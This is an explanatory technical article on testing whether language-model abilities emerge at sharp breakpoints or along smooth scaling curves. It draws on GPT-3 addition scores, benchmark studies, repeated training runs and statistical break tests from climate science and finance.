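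Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On three tasks, log(−log success rate) was nearly linear in log model size, so they used the smaller models to forecast the performance of the largest. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fitting a separate curve to each problem gave a forecast of 5.987 percent, and the true rate was 5.990 percent. This was the most accurate of four forecasts made this way. The least accurate, for a task of guessing films from emoji, was 19 percent too high. Even that forecast is useful, because the success rate was 0.26 percent, which would often show up as zero on an ordinary test of a few hundred items.

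### Putting the curve into the null hypothesis

To test for a break beyond what exact match would create, a researcher can use the straight line on the log(−log) scale as the null hypothesis. The simplest way is to transform each accuracy and run the usual kink test. This fails if any model gets everything wrong or, like the largest GPT-3 on two-digit addition, everything right.

Binomial regression avoids the problem by modelling the number of answers directly. It uses a link function, a transformation of the underlying probability that the model assumes is linear in log size. The complementary log-log link is log(−log(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the event being counted. If the event is a wrong answer, then 1 − q is the accuracy and the link is exactly log(−log accuracy). Counting right answers instead would fit a different curve. In R, the wrong answers therefore come first:

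```r
fit <- glm(cbind(wrong, right) ~ logsize,
           family = binomial(link = "cloglog"), data = d)
davies.test(fit, ~logsize, k = 10)
```

The p-value from the last line is only a rough guide, as with other glm fits to a few models, so simulation is safer. To create each artificial data set, the researcher takes every model's predicted value on the link scale, adds a random amount for the variation between runs, converts the result to an accuracy and uses that accuracy to draw a number of correct answers. Unlike the simulation with normal noise, this one depends on the fitted line and the assumed variation between runs, so its p-value is approximate.

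The null hypothesis now includes assumptions about how models produce answers, and the test can reject it because one of them is false. One assumption is that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true. This doesn't matter much for a single problem. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* uses the chance of getting each step right given that the earlier ones were right, and the product of those chances is the probability of the whole answer even if the steps are not independent. This holds for a model that samples its answers, but a model that always outputs its most likely token gets a given problem right every time or wrong every time, which adds another threshold.

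Differences between problems are a bigger concern. If a test mixes easy and hard problems, accuracy can level off once models have mastered the easy ones, then rise again when they begin to solve the hard ones. The average then bends on the log(−log) scale even if each problem follows a perfect power law.

The loss may also level off above zero. If 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, accuracy stops at about 95 percent and the transformed line flattens at the right-hand end. The line also flattens when the steps of a task improve at different rates. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows its own power law, overall progress on the log(−log) scale can only slow as models grow, because the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task. Unequal steps therefore can't explain a curve that speeds up on this scale.

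### How well real benchmarks fit

The largest check of this null hypothesis is Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that −log(accuracy) falls as a power of training compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. On log-log axes, this is the same straight line with compute in place of model size.

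They fitted the line to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The line's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve with one smooth break, but each curve predicted better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

Before fitting, Krajewski and colleagues removed the effect of guessing from multiple-choice scores:

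corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Without this step, the scores of weak models would level off at chance and bend the transformed line. They also left out every model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. This is sensible for forecasting, but it removes the region where an ability that appears suddenly would emerge. Their results support a straight line for models that are clearly better than chance, but provide little evidence about how models rise above chance in the first place.

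GPT-3's addition scores do cover that region. The table shows them on the log(−log) scale.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.36 | 1.87 |
| 350 million | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| 760 million | 1.21 | 1.76 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 13 billion | −0.53 | 0.91 |
| 175 billion | undefined | −1.52 |

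If exact match alone had created the sudden rise, the values in these columns would follow roughly straight lines. But three-digit addition has a sharp kink at about 6.7 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size reduces the implied loss per token by about 5 percent below that point and 48 percent above it. The t statistic is −33, far beyond the threshold of 3.8 for these eight sizes, and the Davies bound is about 0.00001. Noise is also less of a worry than on the accuracy scale, because the transformation makes sampling error more similar across models.

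The simplest version of the scoring explanation therefore fails on the standard example of emergence, but this doesn't prove that the models changed at 6.7 billion parameters. A power law through the two largest models predicts an accuracy of 0.002 percent at 2.7 billion parameters, where the model scored 0.75 percent. Lucky guesses could explain why the small models do so much better than predicted. A model that had learned only the rough size of a sum would sometimes guess the right number, and a success rate of around 0.5 percent would produce most of the bend.

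Hu and colleagues suggest a different explanation for curves of this shape. They suppose that a model contains several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can solve a problem, and that the best one determines its success. If each circuit follows its own power law, the transformed curve follows one line until a faster-improving circuit becomes the best, and then follows another. They saw progress speed up on the log(−log) scale in five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. In the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The evidence is suggestive at best, since each task had only 20 questions and they didn't test whether the bends could be chance. They describe their check of the circuits explanation as superficial.

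### Multiple-choice questions

No simple transformation straightens the scaling curve for multiple-choice accuracy, because accuracy depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where predictability is lost. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how closely a model's score on each question tracked its training compute.

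On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct choice among all the text the model could have produced had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the answer choices added up to 1 reduced that share to about 40 percent, and replacing these probabilities with accuracy lowered it further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

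Scoring multiple-choice answers as correct or incorrect causes problems because it compares the right choice with a few specific wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right choice a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it gives each of the others 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives one of them the remaining 0.6. The probabilities of the wrong choices fluctuate as models grow, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out the effects.

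The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's sudden rises in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost correlation. Although continuous, it also depends on the incorrect answer choices. A continuous score can therefore remove an artificial jump and still be hard to predict. For a breakpoint test, the loss of correlation mostly means more noise and less power. It is little evidence of whether curves are straight, since a score can jump and still rise consistently enough to have a high rank correlation.

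Testing the log-probability of the correct choice would reduce the noise, but it measures something slightly different. The 2024 paper found that the probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together with compute. A model that learns what kind of phrase belongs in the answer will give all the options more probability without getting better at choosing between them. Its log-probability score would improve smoothly while its accuracy stayed at chance. If it later learned to choose correctly, the log-probability score might barely show the change.

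### When the threshold is what matters

The objection that only the right answer counts applies well beyond arithmetic. In the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If the athlete's jumps vary with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, raising the average from 90 to 110 centimetres raises the success rate from 2 to 98 percent. Measuring height would show steady progress, but someone who has to clear the hurdle cares about the success rate.

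Barak accepts that many sudden rises disappear under another metric, but not that all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Researchers often can't break such a task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it. They might therefore forecast a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do.

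A sharp rise can matter and still be predictable. In the five-model example, a straight line through the exact-match scores of the three smallest models forecasts 0.25 for the largest, far below the true 0.607. A straight line through the same three scores on the log(−log) scale forecasts it exactly. In practice, it is hard to measure an accuracy of 0.0003 and to know which transformation to use. Barak's objection is strongest where nobody knows the steps, because then there is no obvious null curve to test against.

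One way to find out whether a threshold created a break is to move it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recommends measuring accuracy at several thresholds, along with continuous quantities such as loss. If a high jumper improves steadily, raising the bar delays the sudden rise in their success rate. If a new technique adds 20 centimetres to every jump, success rates at several heights will change on the same day.

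Changing the length of the answer has a similar effect under exact match. On GPT-3's raw accuracy scores, the best-fitting kink is at 3.4 billion parameters for two-digit addition and later, at about 10 billion, for three-digit addition, as the scoring explanation predicts. On the log(−log) scale, both tasks bend at around 7 billion, which is consistent with a real change in the models whose apparent location depends on the scoring rule. But two tasks are a small sample, and the family has no model between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters to locate the bend more precisely. Scores that don't depend on a threshold would be stronger evidence, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that some sharp transitions remain under them.

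The correction for testing many curves has to cover every threshold, score and transformation that the researcher tried. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million.

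## Transitions that remain under continuous scores

In one experiment, benchmark scores plotted against a model's training loss instead of its size showed a threshold that remained under continuous scores. Two papers from 2026 cite this experiment for nearly opposite conclusions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* treats it as further support for the view of Schaeffer and colleagues that emergence largely disappears under continuous scores, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites it as evidence that some sharp transitions remain.

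### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved gradually.

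Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right choice and by the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. A model that has learned nothing about the questions averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, and 0.75 if it gives every option 0.25. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

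They make the same objection to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had smoothed out with the Brier score. They think only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks, so the smooth improvement among the smaller ones meant little. This interpretation depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the score.

Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the two multiple-choice exams, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold on GSM8K. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, but all of these stayed near chance on the four benchmarks, so the evidence for what happens past the threshold comes from three training runs. They located the threshold by looking at the plots and did not test for it.

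In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Performance on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, stayed flat and then rose, whether measured by accuracy or by a continuous log-probability score.

Models below such a threshold can still provide useful information. *Forecasting Downstream Performance* describes DataDecide, a 2025 testbed that uses small models to choose between training datasets for large ones. With continuous likelihood scores, results on MMLU and four other benchmarks were more than 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the target compute. Predicting which dataset will do better is a weaker result than predicting when a score will rise above chance, so this doesn't contradict Du and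 colleagues.

### What a loss axis does to the test

Plotting against loss lets a researcher combine models that differ in both size and amount of training text. In the data of Du and colleagues, checkpoints with the same loss got about the same score whatever their size, which was not true of checkpoints with the same compute. A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of text, loss follows

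L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears at loss η, it appears at size

N* = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose that α is 0.3, L∞ is 1.7, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.5. Models then reach a threshold loss of 2.2 at 4.8 billion parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.5, they reach it at 1.6 billion. A breakpoint in size therefore depends partly on the training data, which could explain why abilities appear at different sizes in different model families.

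Plotting scores against loss instead of log size also changes the null hypothesis. A score that rises linearly with log size follows a curve when plotted against loss, because each equal step in log size lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the example below, each model is larger than the last by the same factor, scores ten points higher, and has half the gap between its loss and a floor of 1.5.

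| Model | Loss | Score | Points gained per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 10% | – |
| 2 | 2.3 | 20% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 30% | 25 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 40% | 50 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 50% | 100 |

On the loss axis, the score rises more per unit of loss reduction with each successive model, so with enough models a kink test would reject a straight line even though the gain per model never changed. The choice of axis may therefore partly explain the sharp corner in a plot against loss. It doesn't explain the flat stretch before the corner, because changing the axis only moves points sideways and leaves scores at chance unchanged.

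The loss axis only partly solves the shortage of data points. Three runs provide about 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run share their starting parameters and the order of their training data. If the errors of two checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for pooled model families, the 200 checkpoints are worth about six independent models. Other developers' models are hard to add because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. To compare two OpenLLaMA series trained on different data, Snell and colleagues measured every model's loss on the same held-out text.

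### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, and the breakpoint tests described so far treat its score as an average plus normal noise. Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models from hundreds of random seeds and found that this assumption can be badly wrong. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit addition. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned a method that works on longer numbers.

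As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. The average score and the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy rose more gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously as a model improves, so exact match did not create them.

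They also found clusters in a pretrained language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and continued its training from 80 random restarts on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some runs scored near zero on MMLU and others scored 25 percent or more. Across runs, the distribution of the loss on the answers also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), while that of the training loss had only one. All the runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or above, but it made five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason. The clusters also reflect a modest ability, since a score near zero on four-option questions means that the model failed to answer in the required format.

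*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a 2026 study, avoids these partial restarts. It uses Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

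In individual training runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. At the same time, the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, began to select the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the rise, the model recovered most of the improvement. This is better evidence of an internal change than any score curve. But each task consisted of a single example, and most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so even a gradual rise within that interval would look abrupt.

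*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for grammar. The continuous score was the log-probability of a grammatical sentence minus that of an ungrammatical one. For most grammatical rules, this score generally rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy, while the total training loss fell smoothly. This is evidence for a transition during training, which need not correspond to a breakpoint as model size increases.

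It is unclear how far the randomness extends to larger models and broader benchmarks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across training runs, though some runs differ substantially.

### Testing the chance of success

Suppose that a run scores 90 percent if it learns a task and 10 percent if it doesn't, and that the odds of learning it triple with each larger model.

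| Model | Chance of learning the task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% |

The average never rises by more than 20 points between neighbouring models. But a researcher who trained every model once would have a 61 percent chance of seeing a perfect jump of 80 points, with every model failing up to some size and every larger one succeeding. Different researchers would often see the jump at different sizes.

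A breakpoint test would not protect the researchers. A search for a jump fits such a curve perfectly, so there is no remaining scatter and the test statistic is infinite. Simulating the search with normal noise would also make the jump look significant, because normal noise almost never falls into two tight clusters. Each researcher would correctly conclude that the larger models had the ability and the smaller ones lacked it, but would be wrong to conclude that the ability becomes learnable at the size where the jump occurs.

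Repeated runs solve the problem because, with three runs per size, the probability that all of them agree at every size and still form a perfect jump is only 2.5 percent. The researcher can first check for clusters with Hartigan's dip test, as Zhao and colleagues did. The test measures how far the scores depart from the closest single-peaked distribution.

If there are two clusters, the researcher tests for a breakpoint in the chance of success. This means counting successful and failed runs at each size, fitting a logistic regression of success on log size, and testing for a kink in that line. In the example, the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, so there is no breakpoint. Binomial noise is appropriate because the runs are independent, unlike a single model's answers to many questions. A separate test can check whether the average score of the successful runs has a breakpoint.

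Estimating the chance that a training run succeeds requires a cut-off for success, which is itself a threshold score. Zhao and colleagues used 20 percent accuracy for addition and 50 percent for a counting task. The choice of cut-off matters little if few runs score near it, which a researcher can check by repeating the test with other cut-offs. The number of runs matters more. When the chance of success is 50 percent, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 3.5 with 200, but training a large model 200 times is too expensive.

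A real breakpoint may still exist at a smaller size than a single-run curve suggests. In the addition experiment, the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. On the counting task, one-layer models failed on longer sequences at every width, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity that the task requires. However, it is difficult to prove that smaller models can't learn a task, because even zero successes in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5 percent.

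### Opposite trends that cancel

Averaging over questions can hide as much as relying on a single run. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their continuous score is based on the probability of the correct choice divided by the total probability of all the choices. As training compute increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The opposite trends roughly cancelled until about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, after which both groups improved and the overall score rose sharply.

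The invented scores below show how this works with eight equally spaced models and equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 58 | 22 | 40 |
| 3 | 62 | 18 | 40 |
| 4 | 62 | 18 | 40 |
| 5 | 58 | 22 | 40 |
| 6 | 58 | 30 | 44 |
| 7 | 62 | 42 | 52 |
| 8 | 70 | 58 | 64 |

The average is flat for five models and then rises steeply. A kink at the sixth model has a t statistic of 10.5, far above the threshold of about 4.1 for eight equally spaced sizes. Yet neither the easy nor the hard questions have a sharp break, since the gain in each group never changes by more than four points from one step to the next. Averaging can't make a bend sharper than the sharpest one in the groups, but it can remove the slopes on either side that would have made the bend look unremarkable. In *From Approximation to Emergence*,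 Zhao also warns that combining easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold, and recommends analysing results by difficulty.

Wu and Lo attribute the early decline on hard questions to distractors. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Models below the threshold assigned an average probability of 0.18 to the right answer and 0.29 to the choice that would be correct without the word "doesn't". Models with no understanding of the question would have spread their probability evenly over the four choices, assigning 0.25 to the right answer.

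The pattern appeared on six tasks with reported emergence but not on three tasks without it. Under the continuous score, the total still rose sharply on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic task, but its curve became smooth on a set of Persian questions. The opposite trends were less robust. Under accuracy, the hard questions no longer showed a clear fall and recovery. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct answer, no group declined on the arithmetic or Persian questions.

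The difficulty measure may also have produced part of the pattern. The analysis classed questions as easy if models below the threshold did well on them, then plotted those same models. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly across the answers, while slightly larger ones guess confidently and often make the same guesses. Questions they happened to guess correctly would be classed as easy, and those they guessed wrong as hard. Scores on the two groups would then diverge as models became more confident, even if every question were equally difficult. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting another would be a fairer check, especially if the two sets came from different developers.

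Wu and Lo also used the two trends to forecast the rise. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the extrapolations. On MMLU this predicted the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But they had chosen the threshold by eye from the complete data, and a forecaster working before the rise would not know where to put it.

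### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast a threshold from models that had not reached it. They fine-tuned checkpoints, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task itself. The score still stayed flat and then rose, but the rise began in weaker models, and more examples moved it further. The equation they fitted is the kink model with a flat first segment and loss on the horizontal axis:

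score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, A is the slope after that and B is the starting level. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants to estimate. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues estimated the constants from checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They repeated the method without the later checkpoints to see how far ahead it worked. In CoLA, the fourth task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

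| Task | Error using all the 3-billion checkpoints | Furthest successful forecast | True value inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times the compute | No |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times | Yes |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times | No |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times | Yes |

The errors are small, but a tolerance of 0.1 is generous. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 family, Snell and colleagues equate a difference of about 0.15 in loss with going from 70 to 325 billion parameters. The stated uncertainty intervals were too narrow, since two of the four missed the true value. The forecasts were also fragile, as leaving out only the last checkpoint on CommonsenseQA raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. The GSM8K figure is for the earliest successful forecast, although one made with more data narrowly failed.

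For breakpoint testing, the shift caused by fine-tuning may be more useful than the forecasts. Fine-tuning can move a kink away from the largest model, where it is hard to detect, towards the middle of the available range. The fine-tuned curve also shows that weaker models can acquire the ability with a little extra training, which undermines the claim that it requires a certain size. Estimating where the kink would be without fine-tuning still requires extrapolation. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that the model already has or speeds up a change that would have come later.

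They forecast an unknown threshold only once, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of them. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model trained on the same data to check this. Such checks remain scarce. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which still cites the fourfold forecast, notes that nearly all the evidence that a model's internals can give early warning comes from transitions that researchers already knew had happened.

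## Telling a breakpoint from a smooth curve

Every test so far has used a straight line, on some scale, as its null hypothesis. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't establish a breakpoint, because a smooth curve can also lead to rejection. The steep smooth rise from the first section has no breakpoint, yet a kink at its sixth model has a t statistic of 10.4, against a threshold of about 4.1. Ruling out smooth curves requires a further comparison, and a small family often has too few models for it.

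### What a break test does with a smooth trend

Climate statisticians have the same problem. They disagree about whether global warming has sped up since the 1970s, and some have used break tests, which also return a date, to find out. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that such a date can be meaningless. If the true trend curves steadily upward, the probability that a sup-F test rejects a straight line approaches one as the record gets longer, and the test dates a break that doesn't exist.

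The proof compares S₀, the sum of squared errors around one line, with S(k), the sum around two separate lines that split the data at observation k. The F statistic depends only on the share of the error that the split removes:

ρ(k) = (S₀ − S(k))/S₀ and F(k) = [(n − 4)/2] · ρ(k)/(1 − ρ(k))

If ρ stays above some fixed positive number, F grows at least in proportion to the number of observations n. To show that ρ does stay above such a number, Vera-Valdés first removes the linear part of the trend, which one line and two lines fit equally well. The slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of the steps from each observation to the next. On a curve that bends upward, later steps are larger, so the second line is steeper than the first by at least a minimum amount. A single line can't match both slopes, so it fits worse than two lines by at least a fixed proportion. If the true trend is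 straight, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n and F stays bounded.

A parabola without noise shows how strong the effect is. The squared error around a fitted line grows with the fifth power of the length the line covers, so fitting a separate line to each half of the data leaves 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one sixteenth, of the original error. No other split reduces the error as much, so the test will put the break in the middle of the data. For a parabola observed from 1970 to 2025, the break would be around 1998. With data up to 2040, it would move to around 2005. The two fitted lines also meet exactly at the split, so the result looks like a kink.

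The theorem requires that the trend grow like t·log t or like t raised to a power above one, that the noise not accumulate over time as a random walk does, and that the search leave out a fixed share of the data at each end. It does not cover S-shaped curves, which bend both ways. It also assumes a record that keeps getting longer, whereas a scaling study might add models within a fixed range of sizes. But on a parabola ρ approaches a positive number in that case too, so F still grows with the number of models and the false break becomes more convincing.

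The same confusion arises in measures of volatility. Ben Hajria, Khardani and Raïssi (2017), in *Testing for breaks in variance structures with smooth changes*, show that tests assuming constant variance between breaks can't tell a gradual change in variance from an abrupt one. Smoothing can also make an abrupt change look gradual. In a simulation in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a coefficient drops abruptly from 0.45 to 0.10, and a smoothing method spreads the drop over about a decade on each side of the break. The textbook describes smooth paths and breaks as different prior beliefs about the shape of change.

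### An exponent with no meaning under the null

Vera-Valdés tests for curvature directly instead. One of his models lets the data choose the shape of the curve:

temperature = α + λt + β·(t^δ − t)/(δ − 1) + noise

β sets the amount of curvature, and the exponent δ sets how it is spread over time. When δ is 2, the curve is a parabola, and as δ approaches 1, it becomes t·log t. Under the null hypothesis that β = 0, δ drops out of the equation. This is the Davies problem again, except that the parameter that drops out is an exponent rather than a breakpoint.

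Vera-Valdés doesn't name the problem, but his procedure deals with most of it. He tests only β and reports δ as a description of the shape. His p-values come from a bootstrap that re-estimates δ in every simulated data set, within the same limits of 1 and 10, so the simulated statistics include the effect of searching for the best exponent. The bootstrap also corrects for repeating the test over 432 periods with different end dates. On the full record, only one of five temperature datasets reaches the 5 percent level, with a p-value of exactly 0.050.

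He then repeats the test with δ fixed at values from 1 to 3, which removes the Davies problem. At every value, the test rejects a constant warming rate for the same three datasets. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because curves with different exponents are so similar. After a straight line is removed, the curves for δ = 1 and δ = 2 have a correlation of 0.97, or an angle of about 0.25 radians, compared with 1.84 for a kink search over GPT-3's eight sizes. With independent noise, a Davies correction for searching between those two exponents would raise the p-value by only about 30 percent for a test statistic of 2.5.

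His results support the claim that the warming rate has increased. They don't show that the increase was gradual, because he never tests whether his curves fit the data better than a broken line does.

### Using a smooth curve as the null hypothesis

A better test for a breakpoint starts from a smooth curve and checks whether adding a kink improves the fit. The simplest choice is a quadratic:

y = a + b·x + q·x² + d·(x − ψ)₊ + noise

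The researcher tests d = 0 with the same search over ψ and the same simulation as before. The simulation is still exact when the noise is normal with constant variance.

Testing for a kink against a quadratic instead of a straight line severely reduces power, because a kink in the middle of the data looks much like a parabola. With eight equally spaced models, the two have a correlation of 0.98 once the straight line is removed. A kink must be 4.6 times as large to stand out from a quadratic as clearly as it would from a line. In the earlier example with eight models and a kink in the middle, power falls from 87 percent against a line to about 11 percent against a quadratic, even if the researcher knows where the kink is.

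For scores between 0 and 100 percent, an S-shaped null usually makes more sense than a quadratic. Two options are a logistic curve, which is straight in log-odds, and the curve that exact-match scoring produces from a power law, which is straight on the log(−log) scale. The steep smooth rise is straight in log-odds, but on the log(−log) scale its steps grow from 0.15 to 0.69, and a kink at the sixth model has a t statistic of −7.2. Testing against the wrong smooth null can therefore produce a false breakpoint, just as testing against a straight line can.

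GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how much the conclusion can depend on the null. On the log(−log) scale, adding a quadratic term to the null shrinks the t statistic of the kink at 6.7 billion parameters from −33 to −8.9 and raises the Davies bound on the p-value from about 0.00001 to about 0.02. The kink is still significant, so a parabola doesn't explain the bend. Lucky guessing, suggested earlier, nearly explains it. The table below shows the results of assuming that every model guesses correctly 0.5 percent of the time and that real skill follows a power law on top of that.

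| Parameters | Actual score | Guessing plus power law |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 0.5% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 1.4% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 80.4% |

The curve has only three constants and no breakpoint, and it stays within half a point of every score. It matches the two largest models by construction. The slow improvement among the small models suggests that the guessing rate also rises with size. But the curve fits closely enough that the kink can't count as evidence of a sudden change in the models.

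Theory gives another reason to expect smooth bends. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives an approximation in which the part of the loss that depends on model size is a sum of three power laws. Such a sum bends on logarithmic axes without a breakpoint. This sum is an awkward null hypothesis, though, because its terms are nearly indistinguishable over a narrow range of small models, and slight noise in the data produces large errors in the forecast.

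No single smooth curve will fit every benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that logistic curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56 percent, compared with 1.99 percent for a neural network trained to extrapolate scaling curves. A test with a logistic null would therefore reject it on many tasks for reasons unrelated to a breakpoint.

### Ranking curves with information criteria

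Instead of testing one curve against another, a researcher can rank several at once, as the research group Epoch AI did with eight curves for trends in AI capability. The BIC is one score for doing so. Another is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which with normal noise is

AIC = n·log(RSS/n) + penalty

where RSS is the sum of squared errors and lower values are better. The penalty is normally 2 per parameter. The BIC charges log n instead, which is 2.08 for eight models, so at that size the two criteria hardly differ.

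*Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) shows that the AIC penalty should be 2 for the location of a kink, the same as for an ordinary parameter, but 6 for the location of a jump, because a search for a jump has more freedom to fit the noise. The paper applies this criterion to COVID-19 infections in the United Kingdom, which an earlier study had fitted with separate lines and jumps between them. The results suggested that some of the jumps were not there.

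Their derivation assumes that every breakpoint in the model is real, so it doesn't apply when testing whether a break exists. With GPT-3's eight sizes, the AIC selects a kink over a straight line whenever the largest t statistic exceeds 1.8. By the Davies bound, this could happen up to 35 percent of the time when the true relationship is a straight line. For the BIC, the bound is 33 percent. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) also warns that the AIC often finds far too many changes in practice.

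Smooth change makes the criteria even less reliable. *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (2024) simulated coefficients that drifted smoothly and also had two abrupt breaks. The BIC usually found the true breaks but often added spurious ones. A criterion with a heavier penalty found the right breaks in almost every simulation with at least 200 observations, far more than are available for any model family.

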